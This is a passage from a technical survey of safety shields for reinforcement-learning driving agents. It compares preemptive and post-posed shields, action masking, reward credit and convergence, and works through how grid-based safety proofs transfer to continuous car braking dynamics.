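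The simplest way to make a shield less fragile is to do without the memory of past errors. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool whose shields look up the allowed actions for the cell that contains the current state. In the braking example, such a shield would accept the reading of distance 4 and go on protecting the car, unless the surprise had already put the car in a lost state.

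For lost states, Könighofer and colleagues recommend a fallback, such as braking or the least dangerous action available. A car at distance 2 and speed 3 hits the obstacle at speed 1 if it brakes and at speed 3 if it keeps its speed. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* uses the least dangerous action as the built-in fallback in its preemptive shields.

Uppaal Coshy also lets the user choose what happens when the modelled motion leaves the range that the grid covers. By default, the program stops with an error. The user can instead treat leaving the range as always safe or always unsafe, or have the program check by sampling states outside it. In a test with a bouncing ball that a player has to keep in the air, treating exits from the range as unsafe produced a shield that forbade hitting the ball when it was already moving too fast. This works because only the modelled motion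 can carry the ball out of range, whereas the environment in the game of Alshiekh and colleagues could choose an impossible label at any moment.

Bloem and colleagues review more ambitious methods, including "resilient" systems that tolerate up to *k* violations of the assumptions if they have enough time to recover in between. They conclude that every method they examined falls short of at least one of their goals.

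### Cost and tools

A program can solve the game by starting from the error states and following the transitions backwards, counting how many good actions remain in each state. It handles each transition only once, so the time grows linearly with the size of the game. The braking example has 44 × 3 = 132 transitions.

But the game can be enormous. A model of the car and five other vehicles, each with 44 combinations of position and speed, has 44⁶ states, or about 7 billion. Engineers normally describe such a model compactly by its variables, and *n* on-off variables can produce 2ⁿ states. Brenguier and colleagues note that solving a game described this way can take time exponential in the length of the description. Their program stores sets of states as binary decision diagrams, a compressed form of truth table, and handles circuits with several tens of memory bits. They also had it search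 automatically for coarser abstractions, but the algorithm without abstraction did better on the vast majority of their test problems.

A complicated rule can also require a lot of computation. Alechina and Logan point out that the size of the safety automaton, and therefore of the shield, can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. It can grow on the scale of 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which is about 4 billion for *n* = 5 and the square of that for *n* = 6. Driving rules that count steps are far from this worst case, so the traffic model usually adds more to the computation.

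For full LTL, which includes liveness properties, any algorithm takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. The games are also harder to solve, because the agent has to bring about required events as well as avoid errors.

The tools available in 2026 include Tempest, Uppaal Coshy and PRISM-games. Tempest computes shields from models with probabilities or hostile opponents, and its new Python library, TempestPy, attaches them to agents through Gymnasium, a widely used interface for reinforcement learning. Tempest lists every state individually, which restricts it to small models. Uppaal Coshy accepts models that mix continuous motion with discrete events and passes its shields to a learning program in the same software package. It uses simulation to estimate which cells the system can reach, so it may miss a rare transition. PRISM-games, an established program for solving probabilistic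 games, can compute a strategy but cannot export the full set of allowed actions that a shield needs.

General LTL tools construct a complete controller instead of a shield. Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop (2026) present one in *SemML 2.0* that builds the game piece by piece and uses machine learning to predict which parts matter. If a specification is unrealizable, the tool can return the environment's winning strategy. They report that it solves significantly more problems from the field's annual competition than Strix and ltlsynt.

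Language models have become competitive at the same task. In *Natural Synthesis* (2026), Schmitt, Cosler and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to write a circuit for each specification, or an environment strategy showing that none exists. A model checker tested each answer, and if it found a counterexample, GPT-5.5 used it to try again, up to twice. GPT-5.5 solved 1,467 of the 1,586 problems in the 2025 competition, while the winner, ltlsynt, solved 1,297.

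Such an answer can be trusted because the model checker verifies that the circuit obeys the specification, but that is all it verifies. A controller can pass this check while using only one of several safe actions, so a shield made this way would also need a proof that it forbids no action unnecessarily. The backward algorithm provides that proof automatically.

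## Should the shield limit the agent's choices or overrule them?

A preemptive shield, which offers the agent only safe actions, works best when the agent has only a few actions to choose from and its learning algorithm can handle limits on which are available. A post-posed shield, which replaces unsafe choices, suits continuous steering and braking, and agents that are already trained. Both keep the car equally safe because they use the same set of safe actions. The few existing experiments suggest that whether the shield acts before or after the agent chooses matters less than whether the agent trains with it.

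### One driving step through each shield

Both kinds of shield use λ(*g*, *l*), the set of actions that keep the car in the winning region when the game is in state *g* and the label is *l*. A preemptive shield gives the agent this set, and the car executes whichever one the agent picks.

A post-posed shield receives the agent's choice *a* first. It passes on

- *a*, if *a* is in λ(*g*, *l*)
- otherwise *a*′, a fixed member of λ(*g*, *l*).

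Alshiekh and colleagues allow any safe action as *a*′, provided it stays the same. The shield then updates its own state with the action the car executed, because if it used the rejected action, its state would no longer match the actual drive.

Take the car from the braking example, with five free cells ahead and a speed of 2. Braking and keeping the speed are safe, but accelerating is not. Suppose a half-trained agent brakes with a probability of 20 per cent, keeps its speed with 30 per cent and accelerates with 50 per cent. The car then does the following:

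| Shield | Brakes | Keeps speed | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Preemptive | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Post-posed, always substitutes braking | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Post-posed, substitutes a random safe action | 45% | 55% | 0% |

Behind the preemptive shield, the agent divides each remaining probability by their sum, so braking rises to 20/50.

Post-posed and preemptive shields permit exactly the same sequences of actions, so the highest reward the agent can reach is the same with either. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, derive both shields from a single "maximally permissive" strategy, so the computation does not depend on where the shield is placed. But the table shows that a half-trained agent gathers different experience with each shield.

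### Masking the forbidden actions

An agent behind a preemptive shield has to choose from a list of actions that changes from step to step. The usual technique is action masking, in which the agent receives a yes or no for every action and ignores those marked "no". How masking is done depends on the learning algorithm.

Deep Q-learning trains a network to estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total future reward after taking action *a* in state *s*. The masked agent normally takes the allowed action with the highest estimate, and it explores by picking an allowed action at random. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the mask must also enter the value that the network learns to predict:

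*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *r* is the reward, γ is the discount, and the maximum covers only the actions *a*′ allowed in the next state *s*′. Suppose the car is at speed 2 with five free cells, and the network estimates a value of 10 for accelerating and 6 for the best allowed action. The shield never lets the car accelerate there, so no experience corrects the 10. If the maximum included that estimate, the agent would overrate every state that leads to this one.

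Policy-gradient methods, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjust the probabilities of the actions directly. The network gives each action a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. A mask replaces the score of each forbidden action with a huge negative number, so its probability becomes practically zero. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) proves that learning from the masked probabilities is still a valid policy-gradient update. The network's own score for a forbidden action does not change.

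Programmers can get this wrong by applying the mask when the agent acts but not when it learns. *Gym-μRTS* (2021) calls this "naive" masking. Suppose the car in the example brakes and the result is better than expected. The update raises the score for braking in proportion to 1 minus its probability, and lowers every other score in proportion to that action's probability:

| Masking | Brake | Keep speed | Accelerate |
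|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Naive | +0.8 | −0.3 | −0.5 |

The naive update makes accelerating less likely, although the car never did it. The update adjusts a policy that differs from the one driving the car.

A preemptive shield is easy to attach to PPO and deep Q-learning because both have masked versions. Könighofer and colleagues warn that attaching one to an algorithm without a masked version can be difficult. In *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) used masked PPO in the driving simulator CARLA. Their agent chose among 11 or 21 steering positions and two throttle settings, and the mask left only the steering positions within two steps of the current one. They masked the full list instead of offering a shorter one because "action 0" in a shorter list would mean a different steering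 angle at every step. These masks prevent abrupt steering but have no proof of safety.

### What the agent needs to see

If a rule counts steps, as the lane-change rule does, the agent needs to know the count. It cannot tell the count from the list of allowed actions, because "change lanes" is missing from the list whether the car has to wait three steps or one. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore assume that the agent observes the shield's state as well as the road.

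Shields that enforce comfort rules also need memory. Cano and colleagues study limits on speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) in models that record only positions. Their shields store one position for a speed limit, two for an acceleration limit and three for a jerk limit, and the researchers prove that fewer are not enough in general. An agent that saw only its present position could not tell which actions such a shield would allow next.

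The braking shield is simpler because distance and speed alone determine which actions are safe. An agent that already observes both needs no further information.

### Continuous steering and braking

A program cannot list every safe steering angle, so a preemptive shield for continuous actions has to describe a region. Krasowski and colleagues propose that the agent choose from the full range, and that a formula then squeeze its choice into the safe range:

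*a*′ = *s*₁ + (*a* − *a*₁)(*s*₂ − *s*₁) / (*a*₂ − *a*₁)

The full range runs from *a*₁ to *a*₂ and the safe range from *s*₁ to *s*₂. If steering commands run from −1 to 1 but only −0.5 to 0.5 is safe, a command of 0.8 scales to 0.4.

The method requires both ranges to have the same centre, which is a severe restriction for a car. If every steering angle from −1 to 0.2 is safe, the shield can allow only −0.2 to 0.2, which excludes all sharp turns to one side. The problem is worse for braking. On a scale from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full throttle), a car near an obstacle may have to stay below −0.3, and no range centred on 0 lies entirely below −0.3.

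*Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) extends masking to convex sets, which are regions without dents or gaps. Two of its three methods performed well on four test problems, while the third was slower and earned less reward. One of the two better methods requires the region to have a particular symmetrical form. Convex sets still can't describe some ordinary driving situations. For example, if a car can pass an obstacle on the left or the right but must not drive straight on, its safe actions form two separate regions.

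A post-posed shield avoids this problem because it only has to check the proposed action and know one safe alternative. It can also need less computing time, since a preemptive shield has to check every action. Checking them all is easy if engineers have stored the answers in a table, but may take too long if the program verifies actions while the car is moving. Krasowski and colleagues consider a prepared fail-safe action the only feasible option when time is short and the situation is complex.

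### Which action gets the reward?

When a post-posed shield replaces an action, the reward follows from something the agent did not choose. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each cell of progress. It proposes accelerating, the shield brakes instead, and the car advances by one cell. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to learn from this step, shown here with a penalty of 5:

| Method | Credit for accelerating (proposed) | Credit for braking (executed) |
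|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1 | No update |
| Penalty | −4 | No update |
| Executed action | No update | 1 |
| Penalty and executed action | −4 | 1 |

Alshiekh and colleagues always assign the reward to the executed action. They consider either punishing the rejected action or giving it the same reward. If it gets the same reward, the agent may learn to choose accelerating in situations where the shield makes the car brake instead, because that choice earns the reward for braking. This does no harm as long as the shield stays in place.

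Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the reward to the executed action, since the agent could otherwise associate rewards with the wrong actions. This suits deep Q-learning, which is off-policy, meaning it can learn from an action whether the agent or the shield chose it. PPO is on-policy, so it assumes that the agent's current probabilities produced the data. In the first table, a shield that always substitutes braking makes the car brake 70 per cent of the time, although the agent's own probability of braking is only 20 per cent. An on-policy algorithm that credits braking each time therefore learns from a distorted sample.

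Krasowski and colleagues saw this effect in tests on a simulated quadrotor drone that had to hold its position. When the shield substituted random safe actions, crediting the executed action lowered performance, and the drop was prominent with PPO. A constant penalty for each rejected action worked best on average across five learning algorithms. The penalised agents earned more reward than the average unshielded agent, and the shield intervened less often.

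Alshiekh and colleagues got the opposite result on punishment in a small grid world, where a robot had to visit two regions without hitting a moving opponent. Only a shielded agent trained without punishment found the best route. The two tasks have little in common, so neither result settles how to train a driving agent.

Punishment may also suppress valid actions. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) analyses agents that train without a mask and learn to avoid invalid actions. Because a network uses the same internal features in many states, learning to avoid an action in one state can also make the agent less likely to choose it in unvisited states where it is valid. A car that learned not to accelerate near obstacles might become less likely to accelerate on an open road.

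The agent still needs the shield after training, whichever method of assigning credit is used. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that even a punished agent may keep some unsafe actions in its final policy. A masked agent is no better prepared to drive without the shield, because it never learned what the forbidden actions lead to and could choose one at the first opportunity.

### Which safe action should replace the unsafe one?

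In the braking example, the shield can replace the agent's action with either braking or keeping the speed. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* leaves this choice to the user. It suggests using a fixed action such as braking, the action with the lowest computed risk, or the safe action with the highest *Q*-value.

Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield picks the first safe one. If the list is "accelerate, keep speed, brake" and accelerating is unsafe, the shield picks "keep speed". It chooses an action outside the list only when every listed action is unsafe. The agent can also learn from several actions at once. If a list of three contains no safe action, the agent can make four updates, one for each rejected action and one for the replacement. In the grid world with the moving opponent, the agent that found the best route submitted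 lists of three, while agents that submitted a single action learned worse routes.

With continuous actions, the shield can replace an unsafe proposal with the closest safe action, a method called projection. If the highest safe acceleration is 0.3, the shield turns both 0.4 and 1.0 into 0.3. Both proposals then earn the same reward, so the agent cannot learn from it that 0.4 was closer to safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this "action aliasing". Adding a penalty that grows with the size of the correction would give 1.0 a lower reward than 0.4.

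Projection also tends to leave the system at the edge of the safe set, where few safe actions may remain at the next step. Krasowski and colleagues observed that a few unsafe proposals in a row could leave almost no safe actions. Small numerical errors sometimes left their optimization problem without a solution, so projection still needed a fallback. They advise against projection unless the engineers already have a controller that suits it.

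### Does the agent still learn the best policy?

Given enough experience, some learning algorithms are certain to find an optimal policy in any Markov decision process (MDP). Alshiekh and colleagues show that this remains true with a shield, because the road and the shield together form a new MDP in which each state combines a state of the road with a state of the shield.

A preemptive shield removes the forbidden actions from the new MDP, while a post-posed shield keeps them but gives each one the same effect as its replacement. For example, with five free cells at speed 2, accelerating has the same effect as braking. An algorithm that converges in every MDP therefore converges in the new one under either shield.

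The argument has several conditions:

- The agent must observe the shield's state, unless the road already reveals it. An agent that cannot see the lane-change counter finds that the same action sometimes changes lanes and sometimes does not, for reasons that lie in the past.
- The replacement rule must stay the same over time. It may be random if the probabilities are fixed, and it may depend on the road, the shield's state and the agent's ranked list.
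- The road itself must behave as a fixed MDP, which other drivers may not do if they adapt to the car.
- The algorithm must converge without a shield. Methods that use deep networks usually come with no such guarantee.

If the shield substitutes the safe action with the highest *Q*-value, the substitution isn't fixed, because *Q*-values change as the agent learns. The proof still applies if the agent submits a complete ranking of the actions and that ranking counts as its action.

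The convergence argument for either placement does not cover a shield that changes during training. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, learns its model of the environment during training and by default recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes, so the agent faces a new MDP after each update. Learning can still converge if the shield eventually stops changing, but the proof for a fixed shield does not establish that it will.

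Even when all the conditions hold, the agent finds only the best policy that the shield permits. If the shield blocks a safe overtaking manoeuvre because its model is too coarse, the agent never learns to use it. The proof also gives no bound on how long learning takes. In theory, punishing rejected actions leaves the best achievable reward unchanged, because an optimal agent can avoid every punishment by proposing safe actions. In the grid world, however, the punished agents still had worse routes by the end of training.

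### Cruise control with and without a shield in training

Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, tested replacement rules on a simulated car that has to follow another as closely as possible without hitting it. Either car can accelerate, keep its speed or slow down. One agent trained for 12,000 episodes without a shield, with a penalty of 10 for violating safety. Brorholt and colleagues then attached a shield, which they had estimated from simulations, and compared four ways of choosing among the safe replacements. Another agent trained with the shield from the beginning. Lower costs are better:

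| Shield | Replacement rule | Cost | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added after training | Random safe action | 11,371 | 13.50 |
| Added after training | Fewest interventions | 11,791 | 11.43 |
| Added after training | Lowest cost | 10,768 | 17.43 |
| Added after training | Agent's preference | 11,493 | 14.55 |
| Active during training | None needed | 6,912 | Not applicable |

The three deliberate rules changed the cost by only a few per cent compared with random replacement. The rule for the lowest cost overruled the agent most often, so fewer interventions do not necessarily mean better driving. Following the agent's preference was slightly worse than choosing at random, possibly because the agent had learned its preferences without a shield and they suited a style of driving that the shield then prevented.

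Training with the shield lowered the cost by 39 per cent compared with random replacement. Even the best of the other rules had a cost 56 per cent higher than that of the agent trained with the shield. Brorholt and colleagues found the same tendency in their other test problems, which included an oil pump and a voltage converter.

These figures do not show that preemptive shields are better than post-posed ones, because the comparison changes both when the shield is added and where it is placed. Brorholt and colleagues call a shield "pre" if it is active during learning and "post" if engineers add it afterwards, but their "pre" shield also gives the agent a list of actions to choose from, while their "post" shield corrects the action it chooses. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), by contrast, uses "pre-shield" and "post-shield" for filters placed before and after the agent's decision.

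The ship experiment by Krasowski and Althoff isolates the effect of when the mask is introduced. With the same reward and the same mask, agents that received the mask only after training reached their goal little more than half as often as agents that trained with it. This difference in timing may also explain much of the gap in the cruise-control results.

### Tests of placement alone

The study by Krasowski and colleagues, on a quadrotor and an inverted pendulum, comes closest to a fair test of where to place the shield. They used the same safe states for masking, replacement and projection, and trained each combination of method and learning algorithm ten times. All the shielded agents stayed safe, while the unshielded ones still violated safety after their learning had levelled off. Replacement earned the most reward on average and intervened less than projection.

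Masking gave mixed results on the quadrotor, but most of the algorithms used continuous actions, so the mask had to compress them into a centred range. These results are weak evidence about a car that chooses among "brake", "keep speed" and "accelerate". Krasowski and colleagues report that masking is easy to implement and performs well with discrete actions.

Two earlier comparisons from driving had different results. In a study of adaptive cruise control by Brosowsky and colleagues, an agent with masking learned slightly faster than one with projection. In a study by Wang, an agent with masking reached its goal less often than one with projection, but the agent with masking had only three actions available.

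More recent work has not settled this question. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* provides software for both placements but tests only preemptive shields, and both drone demonstrations in the 2025 review by Könighofer and colleagues also use preemptive shields. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to vary only the placement while keeping the driving agents' safe set and training the same.

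### Choosing a placement

A preemptive shield is the natural choice for a new agent with a few discrete actions. The agent makes every decision itself, nobody has to design a replacement rule, and the reward is always for the action the agent chose. Engineers should give the agent the shield's state as input if the rules count steps, and keep masking unsafe actions after training.

A post-posed shield is easier to build if the car has continuous controls or its learning algorithm has no masked version. It should be active from the start of training. The quadrotor results favour a simple replacement with a modest penalty, but the grid-world results suggest also trying training without the penalty. Random replacement exposes the agent to a wider range of safe actions, but a car may have time to compute only one fail-safe manoeuvre.

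If a trained agent outputs only a single action, engineers can use only a post-posed shield, which needs no access to the network. If they can read the network's scores for all actions, the car can execute the safe action with the highest score. Masking unsafe actions before the agent chooses then gives the same result as correcting its choice afterward from a complete ranked list.

*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a drawback of overruling an agent that has finished training. Most post-posed shields intervene only when the agent is about to take an unsafe action, and the safe actions left by then may be poor. In the braking example, a car that accelerates with six free cells ahead has to brake for the next three steps. An agent that continues training with the shield attached can learn to slow down earlier.

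## When does a proof on a grid hold for a car that moves continuously?

A proof on a grid holds for a real car if the grid allows for everything the car can do from one step to the next. The braking game's grid does not, because its car changes speed instantly, so the shield computed from it would let a real car crash. A grid that does allow for everything makes the car keep longer distances than physics requires. Its proof does not hold if the builders overlooked something, such as a slippery road or a slow brake.

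### The transfer theorem

Suppose engineers divide all the states a car can be in into finitely many cells. A state *x* might be a distance of 32.7 metres and a speed of 11.4 metres per second, and its cell *Q*(*x*) would then be "30 to 35 metres, 10 to 15 metres per second". The model must meet two conditions:

- If action *a* can take the car from state *x* to state *x*′ in one step, the model has a transition from *Q*(*x*) to *Q*(*x*′) under *a*.
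- A cell counts as safe only if every state in it is safe.

Under these conditions, a strategy that keeps the model in safe cells also keeps the car in safe states. At each step, the car only has to look up its current cell and take an action the strategy allows there.

The proof is by induction, like the one for the game. When the car takes an allowed action from a cell that the strategy covers, it reaches a new state whose cell, by the first condition, the model includes as a possible successor. The strategy is safe whichever successor occurs, so it covers the new cell too, and by the second condition the car's actual state is safe.

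Brorholt and colleagues state the theorem in this form for systems that move continuously and partly at random.

A controller that meets the specification may exist for the car even when none exists on the grid, because the grid merges different states, as *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) points out. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) computes shields for a robot that discovers obstacles as it moves. It explains that a sound method cannot avoid this problem, because no algorithm can decide in general whether a nonlinear system has a controller that satisfies a temporal-logic formula.

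### Why the shield must decide from the cell alone

The general form of the first condition is a "feedback refinement relation", which Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015) introduced in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*. *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (2017) gives a compact definition for the case where each state belongs to one cell:

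- Every action that the model offers in a cell is available to the car in every state of that cell.
- For each of these actions, *Q*(*F*(*x*, *a*)) ⊆ *F̂*(*Q*(*x*), *a*).

Here *F*(*x*, *a*) is the set of states the car may reach from *x*, and *F̂* gives the successor cells in the model. The first requirement stops the model from relying on an action the car cannot take.

Reissig and colleagues prove that such a relation transfers liveness properties as well as safety properties. They also prove that the relation is necessary if every controller that works on the model must also work on the real system while observing only the cell.

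Earlier work often used a weaker condition called alternating simulation. It requires the car to have an action that matches each action in the model, but the matching action may depend on the car's exact state. Suppose a car is heading for a post, and one cell contains positions slightly to either side of the post's centre. The car can get past from either side, so the model may include an action "avoid the post". But the car has to steer left if it is left of centre and right if it is right of centre, and a controller that knows only the cell cannot tell which to do. Reissig and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a system of three states and two actions.

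A controller rarely has the exact state, because sensors round their readings and make errors. A controller that translates the model's actions into real ones also has to store the model, which may have billions of transitions. With a feedback refinement relation, the car needs only the table of allowed actions and a function that finds the current cell. This relation also suits a shield, because a shield checks the specific action the agent proposes, and a proof that some other action would have been safe doesn't help.

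If the exact state is available, the action can vary within a cell. *Memoryless concretization relation* (2024) describes a more general condition that allows this, and *Characterizing simulation relations through control architectures in abstraction-based control* (2024) orders such conditions by the kind of controller each permits.

### The obstacle with real speeds

In the braking game, which uses 5-metre cells and 1-second steps, a car moving at three cells per step counts as safe with three free cells ahead. That is 15 metres at 15 metres per second, but a real car braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 15² / (2 × 5) = 22.5 metres to stop.

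The difference arises because the game lowers the speed before it moves the car. In the first second, the game's car travels 10 metres at its new speed of 10 metres per second. A real car slows gradually from 15 to 10 and travels 12.5 metres. It loses another 2.5 metres in each of the next two seconds:

| Speed | Stopping distance in the game | Real stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 0 m | 2.5 m |
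| 10 m/s | 5 m | 10 m |
| 15 m/s | 15 m | 22.5 m |

The premise of the transfer theorem fails at the first step. After one second of braking, the real car is 2.5 metres from the obstacle, but in the game's only successor state it is 5 metres away. The real car hits the obstacle at about 8.7 metres per second, or 31 kilometres per hour.

The shield also permits a crash from farther back. It lets a car travelling at 10 metres per second accelerate when it has 30 metres free. If the real car gains 5 metres per second over the next second, it covers 12.5 metres and has 17.5 metres left, but it needs 22.5 metres to stop from its new speed. In both cases the algorithm solved the game correctly, but the game did not match how the real car moves.

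### A grid that is sound

The repaired model keeps the 5-metre cells and the 1-second steps, and divides the speeds into four bands: up to 5 metres per second, 5 to 10, 10 to 15, and 15 to 20. Each band includes its upper limit but not its lower one. Standing still is a separate state.

If a car with 30 to 35 metres free and a speed in the 10–15 band brakes for one second, its speed drops by 5, into the 5–10 band. It travels 7.5 to 12.5 metres in that second, which leaves 17.5 to 27.5 metres free. The model must therefore list three possible cells: 15–20, 20–25 and 25–30 metres.

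The algorithm must account for the worst of these, 15–20 metres. In the next second, the car may travel up to 7.5 metres, which could leave it only 7.5 metres away, in the 5–10 cell. In the last second, it travels up to 2.5 metres and stops in the 0–5 cell at worst. If the car had started one cell closer, a crash would have been possible in the model.

In the worst case, a braking step therefore costs one cell in the lowest band, two in the next, then three and four. Adding these up gives the distance that the grid requires:

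| Speed band | Farthest travel in one braking step | Cells lost | Distance required by the grid | Worst true stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 m/s | 2.5 m | 1 | 5 m | 2.5 m |
| 5–10 m/s | 7.5 m | 2 | 15 m | 10 m |
| 10–15 m/s | 12.5 m | 3 | 30 m | 22.5 m |
| 15–20 m/s | 17.5 m | 4 | 50 m | 40 m |

The last column is *v*² / (2 × 5) at the top speed of each band. A car at 10 metres per second may now accelerate only if at least 45 metres are free, although 35 metres would be enough.

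The separate standstill state is essential. If the lowest band ran from 0 to 5 metres per second, it would contain both a stopped car and one still rolling at 5 metres per second. The model would then have to allow for another 2.5 metres of travel at every step, so no stopping distance would be enough.

### Rounding at every step

The distance required on the grid is 2.5 metres too long in the lowest band, and 5, 7.5 and 10 metres too long in the next three. The excess is 2.5 metres for each braking step. At each step, the model rounds the farthest travel up to a whole number of cells, for example from 12.5 to 15 metres, and the excess adds up over the steps.

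Smaller cells reduce the loss. With 1-metre cells, the four travel distances round up to 3, 8, 13 and 18 metres, so the grid requires 3, 11, 24 and 42 metres. Cells of 2.5 metres would remove the excess, but only because each travel distance happens to be a multiple of 2.5 metres.

The speed bands also make the required stopping distance longer than necessary. A car at 10.1 metres per second can stop in about 10.2 metres, but the grid rounds its speed up to 15 metres per second and requires 30 metres. Narrower bands would reduce this excess, but shrinking the cells to 1 metre and the bands to 1 metre per second would multiply the number of states by about 21.

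Shortening the time step without shrinking the cells increases the stopping distance that the grid requires. With steps of a tenth of a second and speed bands of half a metre per second, a car braking from 20 metres per second needs 40 steps to stop. It travels less than 2 metres in each step, but in the grid's worst case it crosses into the next 5-metre cell every time, so the grid requires 200 metres instead of 40.

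Rounding can even leave no usable shield. Suppose the brakes achieve 4.9 metres per second squared instead of 5. A car at 20 metres per second then slows to 15.1 in one step, which is still in the top band. Because the model tracks only the band, the car's possible speeds still include 20. The same can happen at every later step and in every other band. On the original sound grid, a 2 per cent loss of braking therefore makes every moving state a losing one, and the shield would never let the car set off. Bands of 1 metre per second avoid this, because each braking step then lowers the car's speed by at least four bands until it stops.

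In their 2024 paper, Brorholt and colleagues give a similar example, in which a point circles a disc-shaped obstacle and never touches it. On a square grid with cells one unit wide, the algorithm still marks every cell as unsafe, because each one contains some state that leads to a cell already marked. Brorholt and colleagues then describe the point's position by its angle and its distance from the centre. That distance never changes, so the marking stops at once. In their three case studies, better coordinates made the grids much smaller, often by several orders of magnitude.

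The braking car also has a suitable coordinate, its spare distance *d* − *v*²/10, which is the distance that would be left after a full stop. It stays constant while the car brakes at 5 metres per second squared. Braking therefore causes no rounding loss on a grid of spare distance and speed, and the boundary between safe and lost states is at a spare distance of exactly zero. Rounding still loses some distance when the car accelerates or keeps its speed.

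### Finding every transition

A cell contains infinitely many states, so a program cannot simulate them all to find the cell's successors. Reissig and colleagues simulate only the state at the centre and calculate how far the others can drift from it. For a cell that extends *r* from its centre in each variable, they bound the drift after a time step *τ* by

*r*′ = *e*^(*Lτ*) *r*

where the matrix *L* bounds how strongly each variable affects the rate of change of the others. Disturbances add a further term.

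In the braking example, the centre of the cell is at 32.5 metres and 12.5 metres per second. A car that starts there and brakes for one second ends at 22.5 metres. Other states in the cell differ from the centre by up to 2.5 metres in distance and 2.5 metres per second in speed, so after one second their distances can differ from 22.5 metres by up to 2.5 + 2.5 × 1 = 5 metres. This gives the range of 17.5 to 27.5 metres found above.

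Whether a controller exists can depend on how tight this bound is. Reissig and colleagues computed a controller for a small vehicle that had to patrol between two places in a maze. When they used a separate bound for each combination of speed and steering, the model had about 37 million transitions and the task was solvable. Using a single bound for all the commands was also sound, but it increased the number of transitions to 43 million and made the task unsolvable.

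Estimating the transitions from simulations is quicker but doesn't provide a proof. Brorholt and colleagues did this for the shield in their cruise-control study. They simulated a few evenly spaced states from each cell and listed the cells that the simulations reached. This list under-approximates the possible successors because it may miss some, and the researchers say that it provides no hard guarantee.

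Shields of this kind were tested with agents that chose actions at random. For the bouncing ball, a shield computed with two sample points per variable failed, but those computed with four or more had no violations in a million runs. There were no violations in the cruise-control test either, which gave 99 per cent confidence that at most five runs in a million would be unsafe. A sound shield for the ball, built with the reachability program JuliaReach, took far longer to compute.

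A model learned from data needs an error bound for the same reason. In *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, Reed and Lahijanian (2024) criticise earlier shields whose guarantees hold only for a finite model estimated from observations. Their method also learns how the system moves, but it calculates how wrong its predictions may be. It then sets lower and upper limits on the probability of each transition, far enough apart to cover the learning error, the noise and the size of the cells. The guarantee therefore covers the real system, but it only keeps the probability of a violation below a chosen threshold.

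### Between two checks

The theorem applies only at the moments when the shield checks the state. This is enough for a stationary obstacle straight ahead, because the distance to it never grows and any crash is still visible at the next check. It is not enough at a crossing, where a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 20 metres between checks one second apart and could drive across a cycle track without being on it at either check.

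In the maze example by Reissig and colleagues, the rule against hitting obstacles applies only every 0.3 time units. At top speed, the vehicle can travel 0.27 length units in that time even when driving straight, which is more than the width of a cell.

The framework lets engineers strengthen the rule so that it also covers the time between checks. The simplest way is to enlarge every forbidden area. At 20 metres per second with checks one second apart, the car is always within 10 metres of where it was or will be at a check, so a margin of 10 metres is enough. But a car that had to stay 10 metres away from every parked vehicle could not use most streets.

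A more precise remedy is to compute the reachable set for the whole step, which is every position the car may occupy from one check to the next. The model then forbids an action only if this set touches a forbidden area. This requires more computation for every cell and action.

### Brakes, tyres and the road

The vehicle in the maze can also switch from full speed forwards to full speed backwards between two steps, because its actions set the speed and the steering angle directly. The proof is correct for this model, but a real car cannot move that way.

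The remedy is to add speed and steering angle to the state and let each action change them by only a limited amount. The maze model has about 91,000 bounded cells for position and direction. Adding 20 values each for speed and steering angle would increase that to about 36 million.

Braking and cornering also share the tyres' limited grip. Suppose the tyres can produce a total acceleration of 5 metres per second squared in any direction. On a bend with a radius of 100 metres, a car at 20 metres per second needs 20² / 100 = 4 metres per second squared to stay on the bend, which leaves √(5² − 4²) = 3 for braking. A model that uses this value until the car stops gives a stopping distance of about 67 metres, instead of 40 on a straight road. The car needs less than 67 metres, because slowing down frees some grip for braking. To avoid this overestimate, the model would have to keep track of the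 bend.

If the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, a car holding a speed of 20 metres per second travels another 6 metres before it slows, for a total stopping distance of 46 metres. If it was accelerating at 5 metres per second squared when the shield intervened, and keeps accelerating until the brakes respond, it needs about 52 metres. Engineers can require the longer distance in every case, or they can add the previous action to the state, which triples the number of states if there are three actions.

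The road surface can have a much larger effect. If a wet or icy road halves the available braking to 2.5 metres per second squared, the distance needed to stop from 20 metres per second doubles to 80 metres. A model that always assumes the worst surface keeps the car far back even on a dry road. Labelling the surface in the model avoids this, but the proof then depends on the car recognising ice before it has to brake.

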